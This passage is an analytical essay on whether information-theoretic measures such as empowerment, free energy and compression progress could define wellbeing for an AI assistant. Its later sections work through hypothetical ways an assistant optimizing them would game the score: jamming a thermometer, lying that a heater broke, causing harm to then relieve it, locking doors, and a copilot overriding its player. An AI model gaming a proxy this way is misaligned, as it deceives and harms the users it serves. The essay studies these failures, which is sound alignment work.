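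A site's average empowerment in bits is therefore the fraction of the time its neighbours are unevenly split. If the neighbours point up or down at random, they split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, so the average is 0.625 bits. If the coupling between neighbours is strong, nearly all the spins line up and the average approaches the maximum of 1 bit.

The sites exert little of this influence. By Chen and Prokopenko's formulas, with a coupling strength of 1, a site that agrees with all its neighbours flips about once in 3,000 opportunities under either flipping rule they tried. Its effective empowerment is about 0.004 bits, but its potential empowerment is still 1 bit, even though a spin can't choose its state.

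The measures also conflict on what is good for a magnet. Free energy, like empowerment, gives its best scores when coupling is strong. Predictive information is higher when coupling is weak, and falls nearly to zero when coupling is strong because the readings hardly vary. So the atoms would be better off in a cooler magnet by the first two measures, but in a warmer one by predictive information.

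A thermostat looks more like an agent, since it senses the temperature and responds to it. Suppose it can turn a heater on or off, and its sensor shows "warm" nine times in ten with the heater on and one time in ten with it off. These are the same probabilities as for Ann's wall, so the thermostat has 0.53 bits. A person who could only work the same heater and read the same sensor would also have 0.53 bits. With a perfect sensor and a heater with 16 settings, each leading to a different reading, the thermostat would have 4 bits, more than the walker on the open grid has over two steps.

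Excluding the thermostat because it has no choice would also exclude people with fixed habits. When the room is cold, the thermostat always turns the heater on, so its effective empowerment at that moment is 0 bits. The commuter who always takes the same bus also scores 0 on this version of the measure.

A bank of switches can have high empowerment without behaving in any particular way. If there are n on-off switches and a sensor that reads their positions, there are 2ⁿ distinguishable settings, which makes n bits, and each extra switch adds another bit. Computer memory is a bank of this kind. An eight-gigabyte memory stick has about 64 billion bits of one-step empowerment, if writing to it is the action and reading it back is the observation. A person who typed five characters a second on a 32-key keyboard, day and night for 80 years, would produce about as many bits.

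The total also depends on how we divide a system into agents, even when the system itself stays the same. Many hallways have a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the light. A single agent that controls both switches has 1 bit, because the light is either on or off. If we treat each switch as a separate agent, each can change the light as long as the other stays put, so each has 1 bit and the total is 2. Dividing a system can also lower the total. If a lamp lights only when both switches are up, and both are down, a single agent with both switches has 1 bit, but two separate agents have 0 each because neither can turn on the lamp alone.

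### Free energy and things that persist

Many supporters of the free-energy principle hold that the line between inside and outside is a physical fact. On their account, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings has a boundary that we can find statistically, and behaves as if it were minimizing free energy. They call this boundary a Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for networks of variables. The variables b form a blanket around the variables s if, once you know b, learning s tells you nothing more about all the other variables, z:

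p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Markov blankets with a burglar alarm. The alarm reacts to movement, which may come from a burglar or the neighbour's cat. A power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours phone the owner when they hear it. The blanket around "movement" contains its two possible causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). If you know all four, you learn nothing more from a phone call about whether anything moved.

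In this example the blanket only shows which variables are useful for inferring others. Bruineberg and colleagues trace how the concept became a claim about physical boundaries. In a 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affect one another only at short range. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. It surrounded them much like a cell membrane. Other writers later described anything with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent that gathers evidence for its own existence.

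Bruineberg and colleagues object that short-range forces made such a ring likely from the start. Its location also depended on two choices Friston could have made differently, the number eight and the threshold for counting two particles as connected.

Their best counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's spinal neurons make the leg kick if the brain sends a command or if a doctor taps the tendon with a hammer. Like the power surge, the hammer is another cause of the same effect, so it belongs to the blanket around the brain's command and would be part of the patient's sensory surface. If we left out such causes, the boundary would no longer be a Markov blanket. A more detailed model, with separate steps for the tendon and the nerve, could put the blanket somewhere else, so we have to choose a model before we can find the boundary. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022),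 a commentary on the paper, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an agent must represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause, and it locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show how far the theory stretches by applying it to the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Two metal balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and start to close the steam valve, and when it slows down they drop and open the valve again. Baltieri and colleagues treat the angle of the arms, ψ, as the governor's observation, and give the governor a model in which the angle tends towards a target, ψ₀. Its free energy is then approximately

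F ≈ ½ [π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(π₁π₂)]

Here μ is the angle the governor "expects", μ′ is how fast that expectation changes, α is how strongly the model pulls the angle towards the target, and π₁ and π₂ are the weights on the two errors. If α is very large, μ settles on ψ₀ almost at once, and all that remains is a rule for action:

da/dt ≈ −c(ψ − ψ₀)

The rule reduces the gap between the actual angle and the target. With a suitable constant c, it is the same as the standard engineering equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state. This steam-era device therefore minimizes free energy in the same mathematical sense that people are claimed to.

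Baltieri and colleagues note that one could equally call the engine the agent and the governor its environment. In their view, the model is a description that an observer finds useful, and looking for it inside the governor is a category mistake. They compare that mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes a distinction that might help, between being a model and having one. An outside observer can treat the governor as a model of its environment, but the governor doesn't have a model that it uses. Brains are better described as having models, and this may be relevant to imagination, voluntary action and perhaps even the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. Scientists can justify saying that a system has a model if the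 hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. The distinction is promising for understanding wellbeing, because imagination and consciousness plausibly matter to how a life goes. But it is an addition to the theory, since the formula for free energy is the same for the governor and the brain.

Critics have also questioned the mathematics. Bruineberg and colleagues report that Biehl and colleagues (2021) found inconsistent treatments of Markov blankets in papers on the principle. Friston and colleagues partly accepted this and set out more detailed conditions. Aguilera and colleagues (2021) argued that, under the assumptions they examined, changes in free energy describe an average over many possible trajectories and give no information about what a particular agent will do. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models of systems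 that are out of equilibrium, as living things are, and questions the assumption that a blanket forms when the inside and outside have no direct connection.

In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) defends the free-energy principle against Bruineberg and colleagues. He disputes their distinction between Pearl blankets and Friston blankets, and assesses their argument in light of instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools and need not represent what exists.

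Neither side's position makes free energy a good guide to which systems have wellbeing. If Markov blankets are only tools, a system's free energy depends on how somebody chose to describe it. If they are real, and everything that persists has one, then the measure applies to far too many things. Bruineberg and colleagues note that researchers have already modelled the Earth's climate and enzyme reactions in these terms. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets to sort physical objects into types, and an object's type depends on its environment.

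### Information that a system needs to survive

One could keep the formulas but restrict the systems they apply to. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) offers one possible criterion. It defines semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to continue existing.

1. Choose a system, its environment, a length of time, and a measure of how well the system persists, which they call its viability.
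2. Scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, let time run, and see how much viability changes.
3. Try partial scramblings, and find the one that destroys the most information while leaving viability as it was. The bits that survive this are the semantic information.

Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble faster. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air leaves it much the same an hour later. But if someone moves birds that have hidden food for the winter to random places, the birds can't find it and are more likely to die within the year. Information about the environment therefore has a high value for the bird's survival, but very little for the rock's or the hurricane's.

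Suppose an animal knows which of two places contains food and also has 1,000 bits of information about its environment that don't affect its survival. It has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment, but only 1 bit is semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places and can eat any food within one place of itself. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which gives it 2.32 bits of information. Only 1.37 of those bits are semantic, because it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places and doesn't need to tell them apart.

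Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure viability as negative entropy. For every arrangement of its atoms in which an *E. coli* bacterium is alive, there are roughly 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements. A system with high entropy, which could be in any of a great many states, is therefore very unlikely to be in one where it survives. Low entropy is necessary for survival but not sufficient. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low without remaining the same kind of thing.

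This filter excludes the memory stick, because nothing stored on it helps it last. It also avoids the need to invent a goal, because survival applies to every system. But as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge, the scientist still chooses the measure of viability, the boundary and the timescale, and some choices let machines qualify. A thermostat lasts just as long if it misreads the temperature, but if we draw the boundary around the whole house, information about the temperature can help the house last by keeping the pipes from freezing. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where its charger is resembles the bird if we count a flat battery as a failure to persist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary and timescale that maximize semantic information, which might identify agents automatically but would not show whether they can suffer.

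The number of semantic bits would also be a poor measure of how well an agent is doing. It includes information that harms survival as well as information that helps it, so when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it, the information that harms it adds to its total. Everything the beekeeper knows about her friends also counts as meaningless unless they help to keep her alive.

### Goals and adaptation

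*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) tests for agency by comparing two kinds of description of a system. A device description specifies the output for each input, while an agent description specifies what the system is trying to optimize. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, based only on its behaviour. For example, suppose both kinds are equally likely at first, and an object in a maze takes a roundabout path to some food. If this path has a probability of 1 in 20 under the agent descriptions and 1 in 1,000 under the device descriptions, the odds are 50 to 1 that the object is an agent.

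The test doesn't clearly show whether the thermostat is an agent. "Turn the heater on below 20 degrees" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" explain its behaviour about equally well, so the answer depends mostly on how likely we thought agents were to begin with. A spin that tends to settle into its lowest energy state poses a similar difficulty.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, an AI system that no longer learns may fail the test even though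 the process that trained it passes. We therefore have to decide whether a system includes the process that produced it, as well as which physical parts it includes.

A few more cases help to compare these tests. One is a patient who is conscious and in pain, but is completely paralysed, can no longer learn, and relies on nurses to keep her alive.

| System | Needs information to survive? | Better described by a goal? | Would adapt if its actions had other effects? |
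|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of switches | No | No | No |
| Site in a magnet | No | Hard to say | No |
| Thermostat | Not on its own | Hard to say | Not without its designers |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes, to find its charger | Probably | Yes, if it can relearn |
| Food-caching bird | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paralysed patient | No, because the nurses act for her | No behaviour to go by | No |

The vacuum cleaner does better on the tests than the patient, although she can suffer and it almost certainly can't. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the tests to decide which systems the wellbeing measures apply to. It is no criticism of the researchers, who were looking for meaning or agency and didn't offer their tests as a guide to who has wellbeing.

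### Manufacturing welfare

Without a filter, an AI system whose goal was to increase the total number of bits would do best to manufacture memory. By the typing estimate, eight billion people produce as many bits in their lifetimes as about three million 20-terabyte hard drives can hold. That estimate leaves out everything people can do besides type, but a manufacturer can always add more drives, so the drives would eventually count for more than everyone alive, however we weigh one person against another.

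The simplest remedy is for the designers of a single-user assistant to specify that only the user's score counts. The assistant then doesn't need to detect agents. This is sensible, but the designers still have to decide what counts as part of the user. If a prosthetic hand does, a phone might too, and perhaps also a program that pays the user's bills. Each of these has its own inputs and outputs, so including it adds bits to the user's score.

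A system that affects animals, infants or other AI systems needs a more general rule, because nobody can list everyone concerned in advance. The rule has to specify which things can be well or badly off, which is a hard question in ethics. Hedonists, for instance, would include only things that can feel pleasure or pain. Under any theory of wellbeing, most of the moral judgement lies in deciding whether an infant, a dog or a laptop counts, and what would be good for it.

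## What optimizing compression, prediction or low surprise produces

If an assistant's designers decide that only the user's score counts, they will tell the assistant to raise it as far as it can. To predict what the assistant will then do, one has to look for the easiest way to reach the highest score and ignore the pleasant examples that suggested the measure, such as scientific discovery or a warm house.

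Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, gives the reason in a talk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. In his fable, programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by making the people around it happy, so it seems to work well. When it becomes more capable, it proposes injecting people with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs, and it looks for ways to make people's brains produce more opiates. Once it is very powerful, its best plan is to fill the galaxies with microscopic smiling faces, because smaller smiles leave room for more of them.

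The fable doesn't show that any real system would behave this way. But what maximizes a formula depends only on the formula and on what is possible, so one can look for it without forecasting how AI will develop. Yudkowsky warns that people are bad at this search because they discard absurd candidates before checking how well they score.

### Compression progress and the revealed key

At an early conference on advanced AI, Schmidhuber proposed giving such systems the goal of better compressing data about the world, since both science and art achieve this. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that a machine could achieve far more compression than science or art by encrypting a long string of ones, showing the result, and then revealing the key. The stream looks random and nobody can compress it until the key is revealed, after which a few words describe all of it.

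The neighbour who worked out how the lamp behaves made 500 bits of compression progress in nearly three years. A one-terabyte drive holds 8 trillion bits, and a 256-bit key can encrypt them all. An AI that read the encrypted drive and then received the key would make 16 billion times as much progress as the neighbour, and could repeat this with a new key.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a similar objection from Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence that looks random. Suppose it turns a seed of n bits into 2n bits. An agent that can't see the pattern has to store all 2n bits, but once it learns the seed, it can store just the seed and the short generator program, which take about n bits. The compression progress is therefore about n bits, and anyone can increase it by choosing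 a longer seed.

Looks points out that the objection depends on how the agent counts the cost of a description. With a seed of a million bits, and ignoring the length of the generator program, the costs are roughly these:

| What the agent counts | Bits before it learns the seed | Bits afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, when it can't search for the seed | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
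| Length only, with unlimited free computation | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Length plus the logarithm of running time | 1,000,020 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

If the measure of compression ignores running time, the agent did not need to be told the seed, because it can store the beginning of the sequence and a short program that tries every possible seed until one fits. If the measure adds the logarithm of running time, this search adds only about log₂ n bits, so learning the seed reduces the compressed length very little.

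Neither exception helps a real agent. Even a seed of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, far too many to try. Schmidhuber also intended his principle for agents with limited computation, and an agent that could find every pattern immediately would have no progress left to make.

Looks therefore suggests weighting the data in advance, so that progress on books or images of human faces counts but progress on a pseudorandom sequence doesn't. He calls the result less elegant but perhaps more practical. It probably also describes people better, since they care about faces and relationships before they find any pattern in them. But if the data need weights, bits of progress are not valuable in themselves. Somebody has to decide what is worth understanding, and that decision is most of what defining a good life involves. The designers would also have to specify the weights carefully. If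 pictures of faces count, an assistant could earn credit by encrypting a million of them and then revealing the key, and the designers would have to add another exception.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that what helps an artificial system learn may not help a person, because the two learn differently and start with different knowledge. An AI assistant that measured progress with its own compressor might therefore choose experiences that teach it something but bore the user.

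Following the user's choices wouldn't necessarily maximize progress either. Looks cites evidence that people value a reward r that is t steps away at about r/(1 + t). Suppose a person can have 10 units of progress now or 15 one step later. The later reward is worth only 7.5 now, so they take the 10. Ten steps earlier, the rewards would have been worth 0.91 and 1.25, so the person would have preferred to wait. Looks suggests that people therefore most enjoy works that limit how fast a person can take them in, even when a perfectly patient person could get more from something else.

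### Worlds full of pointless regularity

Unlike compression progress, predictive information doesn't run out once someone has learned the pattern. An assistant that maximized it would look for a world that changes constantly in a fixed order.

Such worlds are easy to build. The prisoner who hears a clock strike the hours has 3.58 bits of predictive information. A clock that shows every second of a twelve-hour cycle would give him log₂ 43,200 = 15.4 bits. Replacing one wall of his cell with 10,000 lamps that go through every possible pattern in a fixed order would give him 10,000 bits, though he would still be in prison. He doesn't have to understand the order, because predictive information is a property of the sequence.

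An assistant could have a similar effect on a free person by giving them a timetable. A schedule that assigns a different activity to each minute of the year and repeats every year provides log₂ 525,600, or about 19 bits, whether or not any of the activities are worth doing. The person would lower the score by doing something else on impulse.

Robots that maximize predictive information do better than the lamp example would lead us to expect, because they have to produce the changes with their own bodies. But Martius and colleagues avoid calling the process learning, because their simulated humanoid never settled on a final behaviour. The rule that adjusts the robot's controller amplifies small fluctuations, which makes the robot's movements less stable. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* calls this kind of exploration "stimulation-driven" and says it does not by itself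 make an agent learn fast.

*Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (Zahedi, Martius and Ay, 2013) tested whether predictive information helps a robot that also has a task. In one experiment, a simulated cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it near the middle of a track. A well-balanced pole hardly moves, so the sensor readings vary little and predictive information is low when the cart succeeds. The other experiments used a deliberately difficult control problem and a six-legged robot that had to walk. Zahedi and colleagues concluded that adding predictive information to the task reward is not generally advisable. On hard tasks, it greatly sped up learning, but the robots' final performance was worse.

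The pole example is a warning because people also value some states that involve little change, such as sleep or sitting quietly with a friend. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) says more generally that predictive information should rise as a robot learns to behave well, but that it is not at all clear whether maximizing it would produce good behaviour.

### The dark room

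Minimizing surprise seems to favour a world where little changes. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes a dark, silent, empty room where each moment is like the last. Anyone who sat there could soon predict everything they sensed. If people only wanted to minimize surprise, they would find such a room and stay there, but most people would find several hours in it dreadful.

Hunger wouldn't necessarily drive an agent that minimizes surprise out of a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die, and that his brain could predict this perfectly well. In a short note, Klein (2020, *Predictive Processing*) traces the problem to how little the theory contains, since it has no desires, drives or reward signals.

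Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) had already debated the dark-room problem in an article written as a conversation. Friston distinguishes the variability of what an agent senses, H(s), from its average surprise given its own model, H(s|m). A dark room lowers H(s), but the free-energy principle concerns H(s|m). A cave doesn't surprise animals that evolved to live in one, but people have evolved to expect food, light and company. If a person's model gives darkness a probability of one in a thousand, each dark moment has a surprise of 9.97 bits, so the person will leave the room.

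Thornton argues that almost any behaviour can reduce surprise under a suitably chosen model. He imagines several robots filming a football match, each minimizing surprise under a different model. One expects images to consist of blobs of colour, so when a pink blob appears it does nothing. Another expects neighbouring pixels to differ, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room and films that. A third understands football and recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, so it flees. Friston replies that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise. Clark objects that this only works once someone has specified the robots' job and the period over which to average surprise.

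Sun and Firestone compare Friston's solution to an old argument in psychology. B. F. Skinner held that rewards explain all behaviour, and when Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner said that they reward themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. Saying that people give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds has the same problem, since one could explain any other behaviour that way.

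In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply that an agent that minimizes surprise over a long period has to explore now to predict better later, so it will leave the dark room. They concede that this may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that agents make optimistic predictions, for example that they will have enough to eat even in a famine, and then act to make those predictions true.

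Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. People would still want to leave, even with their bodily needs met. Explaining this by saying they optimistically expect to see friends requires knowing what they want, because an ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day alone. Curiosity doesn't explain everything either, since a terminally ill patient may take a long-awaited trip even though better predictions will soon be of no use to them.

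Some defenders of the free-energy principle agree with parts of this. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this use of "optimism", because an agent that expected to sit in the dark would count as optimistic too. Constant, Friston and Clark (2024), in *Cultivating creativity*, accept that an agent can escape a dark room only if it already believes it should. In their maze simulation, they gave the agent a strong aversion to its current position so that it would not stay there.

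The principle may still work as a theory of the brain, because scientists can try to discover what people expect and where those expectations came from. A designer who wants to use it to define wellbeing has a harder task, because they must supply the expectations of food, light and friends that make the dark room bad for the user.

### Three ways to lower a user's free energy

Even with a good list, an assistant can lower a user's free energy without improving their life. According to Friston and colleagues, an agent can reduce surprise by changing what it senses, what it predicts or the model itself. An assistant could therefore reduce a user's surprise by improving their conditions, but also by making those conditions monotonous or lowering the user's expectations.

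An assistant can reduce a user's surprise by making life monotonous if the model used to measure surprise contains only what the user has learned to expect. Someone who eats one of eight dinners, chosen at random, has 3 bits of surprise every evening. If the assistant serves soup every night, the surprise soon falls to 0.

Lowering expectations works even when the model includes preferences. Sun and Firestone note that if a thirsty person predicts that they will drink, they can remove the mismatch by drinking or by predicting that they won't, and the second may be easier. The occupant of the cold house is in the same position. At first they expect the thermometer to show "warm" with a probability of 0.99, and expected free energy is again the average surprisal of the readings:

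| What the assistant does | Room | How often the thermometer shows "warm" | Occupant's expectation of "warm" | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cold | 10% | 0.99 | 5.98 bits |
| Turns on the heater | Warm | 90% | 0.99 | 0.68 bits |
| Persuades the occupant to expect cold | Cold | 10% | 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
| Jams the thermometer at "warm" | Cold | 100% | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |

Persuasion scores slightly better than the heater, though it leaves the occupant as cold as before. With the heater on, the thermometer still shows "cold" one time in ten, which is very surprising to an occupant who strongly expects "warm". If the occupant lowered that expectation to 0.90, the warm house would also score 0.47 bits. At best, the formula scores a warm person the same as a cold one who has given up on warmth, so any penalty for the heater's electricity use would favor persuasion.

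Lowering one's expectations is sometimes wise. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who thinks she is a maths whiz, discovers that she isn't that good at maths, and revises her view of herself. They say that whether someone acts or revises depends on how confident they are that acting will succeed. This is plausible, but it also means an assistant could weaken a user's goals by undermining that confidence. A good friend would want to know whether the heater works before advising the occupant to get used to the cold, but the expected free energy after persuasion is 0.47 bits whether or not it works.

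A designer could block the persuasion by scoring the user against their initial preferences. The assistant would then gain nothing by talking the user out of wanting warmth, but the score would also ignore any change of mind the user had for good reasons. The assistant could also still gain by jamming the thermometer, unless the preferences were about the state of the room or the person rather than the readings.

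*ICU Delirium as a Failure of Predictive Synchronization* takes that approach in a model of a hospital room that adjusts light and sound for a patient in intensive care. The room chooses its actions by minimizing expected free energy, with preferences for the patient to have clear thinking, low emotional reactivity, and a body clock that matches the time of day. These are sensible aims for a patient at risk of delirium, but the designers chose them, and some, such as low emotional reactivity, would not suit everybody.

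An assistant that only tries to make its predictions about the user come true would be even worse. Sun and Firestone consider a man who expects to drink too much on a night out and asks his friends to watch him. If his friends only wanted to minimize their prediction error, his warning would lead them to expect heavy drinking and perhaps to encourage it. An assistant with the same goal would have the same reason to encourage him to drink.

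### Harm followed by relief

If valence is the rate at which free energy falls, as Joffily and Coricelli propose, a comfortable life in which nothing changes has a valence of 0. An assistant can produce positive valence in such a life only by improving something, and the easiest way to do that is to make something worse and then fix it.

Suppose the heater is on and free energy is steady at 0.68 bits. If the assistant switches the heater off, free energy rises to 5.98 bits, and switching it back on lowers free energy by 5.30 bits. If the assistant gets credit for each reduction while the user blames the boiler for the cold, it gets 53 bits of credit a day by repeating this cycle ten times and none by leaving the heater on. Users who rate an assistant only after it has solved a problem would create this incentive.

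Subtracting the rises makes every complete cycle add up to zero, so cycling no longer raises the score. But an assistant that can make things worse before scoring starts still gets credit for fixing them.

Averaging how the user feels over the day creates a different problem, because valence is a rate and the assistant can control how long each change takes. It could open every window and let free energy rise to 5.98 bits in one minute, then warm the house so slowly that free energy takes the rest of the day to return to 0.68 bits. Valence would total zero for the day but be positive for 1,439 of the 1,440 minutes. The user would almost always answer "good" if asked at random moments whether they felt good or bad.

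A user would soon get used to a regular cycle. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that people are drawn towards a goal when they reduce error faster than they expected, so relief that arrives on schedule should lose its appeal. The assistant could then make the relief irregular, like a slot machine's payouts, or keep the user's expectations low.

Lowering expectations is an especially effective way to raise valence under Pattisapu and colleagues' definition, which is the utility of an observation minus the utility the agent expected. Suppose the assistant leaves the heater on but convinces the occupant every morning that it has broken. The occupant expects a utility of −5.98 but gets −0.68 on average, so readings bring an average of 5.30 bits of valence for as long as the occupant believes the lie. Valence averages zero when forecasts are accurate, so the assistant can keep it positive on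 average only if the occupant's forecasts stay wrong.

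## What optimizing a person's empowerment produces in theory

Having more options usually helps people get what they want, which makes empowerment a more plausible target than compression progress or low surprise. Jacob Cannell argued for it in detail in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, and commenters raised many of the main objections.

### Cannell's argument

Agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. For example, a woman who wants to become a surgeon and another who wants to sail round the world would both benefit for now from money, good health, knowledge and useful friends. Cannell builds on this idea roughly as follows.

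1. Most long-term goals are easier to reach for someone who has more options.
2. A plan that maximizes a person's options is therefore close to the plan that best serves their long-term goals, whatever those are.
3. A capable AI will need to estimate its own empowerment anyway, and will need models of other people.
4. Designers can therefore turn a selfish AI into an altruistic one by having it maximize other people's empowerment instead of its own.
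5. Such an AI doesn't need a detailed model of what people value.

In the second and most important step, Cannell claims that as a person's discount factor β approaches 1, the plan that maximizes their discounted power approaches the plan that maximizes whatever they value. The discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies the value of something for each year they have to wait for it. Cannell doesn't prove the claim in the essay, but relies on existing theorems about instrumental convergence. If he is right, Goodhart's law doesn't apply to empowerment, because the proxy gets closer to the real goal the further ahead the AI plans. An AI that optimized empowerment would also not lock in today's values. Cannell thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to change anyway.

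However, the two women's plans are alike only at the start. Eventually one has to spend her savings on medical school and the other on a boat, and each purchase closes off options. Someone who wants power as a means will use it once they have enough, but an assistant whose final goal is the person's power never treats any amount as enough.

Very patient planning doesn't help. Suppose your savings grow by 3% a year and you want to spend them on good dinners. Each year of waiting multiplies the number of dinners you can buy by 1.03 and the present value of each dinner by β, your discount factor. If β is 0.95, the product is 0.98 and eating now is better. If β is 0.99, the product is 1.02 and waiting a year is better. The same will be true next year, so you will never eat. In this example, patient people's plans converge on hoarding. A mortal person has to stop saving at some point, and Cannell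 accepts that death limits how patient anyone can sensibly be.

### What Cannell concedes

The "almost" in the title refers to several limits of empowerment as an objective. Empowerment always favours the long term, so an expensive meal eaten at home alone counts for nothing. Cannell would have the AI learn short-term wants directly from people and use empowerment only for the long term, which he thinks is harder to learn. He also grants that people care about one another, and that maximizing what a single brain can bring about could be "a tragic failure". Empowering humanity as a whole might avoid this, but he leaves open how to add up the empowerment of many people.

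One commenter objects that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Cannell replies that much fun is related to empowerment, as the most popular kinds of video game suggest, so an empowering AI would keep fun or improve it. At best, this argument shows that the AI would protect the kinds of fun that make people more capable. It doesn't address suffering that leaves a person's abilities intact, like the chief executive's nerve pain.

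Another commenter thinks Cannell repeats the mistake Schmidhuber made with compression progress. Friends and social status are empowering, but people chose them as examples because they already liked them. An AI that searched for the most influence might find something other than friends or status.

### A board of useless switches

*Goal Revelation*, by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, gives an example of this. A person stands in a hall with four doors and a board of seven switches. Each door leads to a room with a different one of the four things the person might want, and anyone who enters a room stays there. The person has three steps, and at each one they can try a door, flip a switch or wait. An assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

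If the switches work, each step has 8 distinguishable results: the person flips one of the seven switches, or nothing changes because they wait or try a locked door. Three steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, and log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will therefore lock the doors and make the switches work. The person then can't reach their goal, whichever it is, though they would be certain to reach it if the doors worked.

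The paper counts whole histories, but the same formulas can be applied to other horizons, and one can also count only the final states:

| Horizon | Switches, whole history | Doors, whole history | Switches, final state | Doors, final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 bits | 2.32 bits | 3 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 3 steps | 9 bits | 3.70 bits | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 30 steps | 90 bits | 6.92 bits | 7 bits | 2.32 bits |

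A longer horizon makes the problem worse. Discounting doesn't solve it either, because the switches score higher at every horizon and therefore in any weighted average across horizons.

A defender of empowerment could reasonably reply that in real life the rooms would lead somewhere. If each room contained eight working switches of its own, the doors would score higher at any horizon of six steps or more, but because of the extra switches, not because the person had reached what they wanted. If a man's dying father were in one of the rooms and it led nowhere else, being able to enter it would add very little to the man's score.

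Choosing different variables removes the failure. If the only outcome that counts is which room the person is in, the switches score 0 bits and the doors score 2.32. But then somebody has to know that the rooms matter, and empowerment was attractive because it wasn't supposed to require that knowledge. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the world. For example, we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. Choosing among four goals takes only 2 bits of influence. Their example shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common, though most surroundings contain far more things a person could adjust than things anyone has a reason to adjust.

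### Landing the spacecraft

Even an assistant that opens the doors may get more reward if the person doesn't go through one. A person in the hall has 3.70 bits of three-step empowerment, and one who has entered a room has 0. Suppose the assistant is rewarded with the person's empowerment at three successive moments. If the person enters a room after the first, the assistant gets 3.70 bits in total. If it persuades them to wait in the hall, it gets 11.10.

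Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, found something similar in a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They trained a copilot that shared the controls but did not know where the player wanted to land. Its reward combined success in the game with a rough proxy for the player's empowerment, the variation in the craft's final position over ten random continuations. With a small weight on this proxy, the copilot steadied the craft, which made it easier to land. With too large a weight, it overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still reach many places, whereas landing ends the game.

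When a commenter raised this result, Cannell replied that the game is too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew could live for years after landing, landing safely would be the most empowering plan. He also describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant with a short horizon kept its partner out of a narrow tunnel, where the partner would have had few options. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved aside and let the partner reach a reward at the end.

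So a longer horizon helps when waiting uses up options, or when a commitment leads to new ones. Cannell argues that many apparent sacrifices lead to new options. Tourists who pay for a deep-sea submarine trip, for example, gain knowledge and a good story to tell their friends. But some commitments reduce a person's options permanently, and an assistant that looks further ahead counts more of that loss. A monk who takes lifelong vows gives up most of the lives he could have led, and a mother who leaves her career to nurse a disabled child may never return to it.

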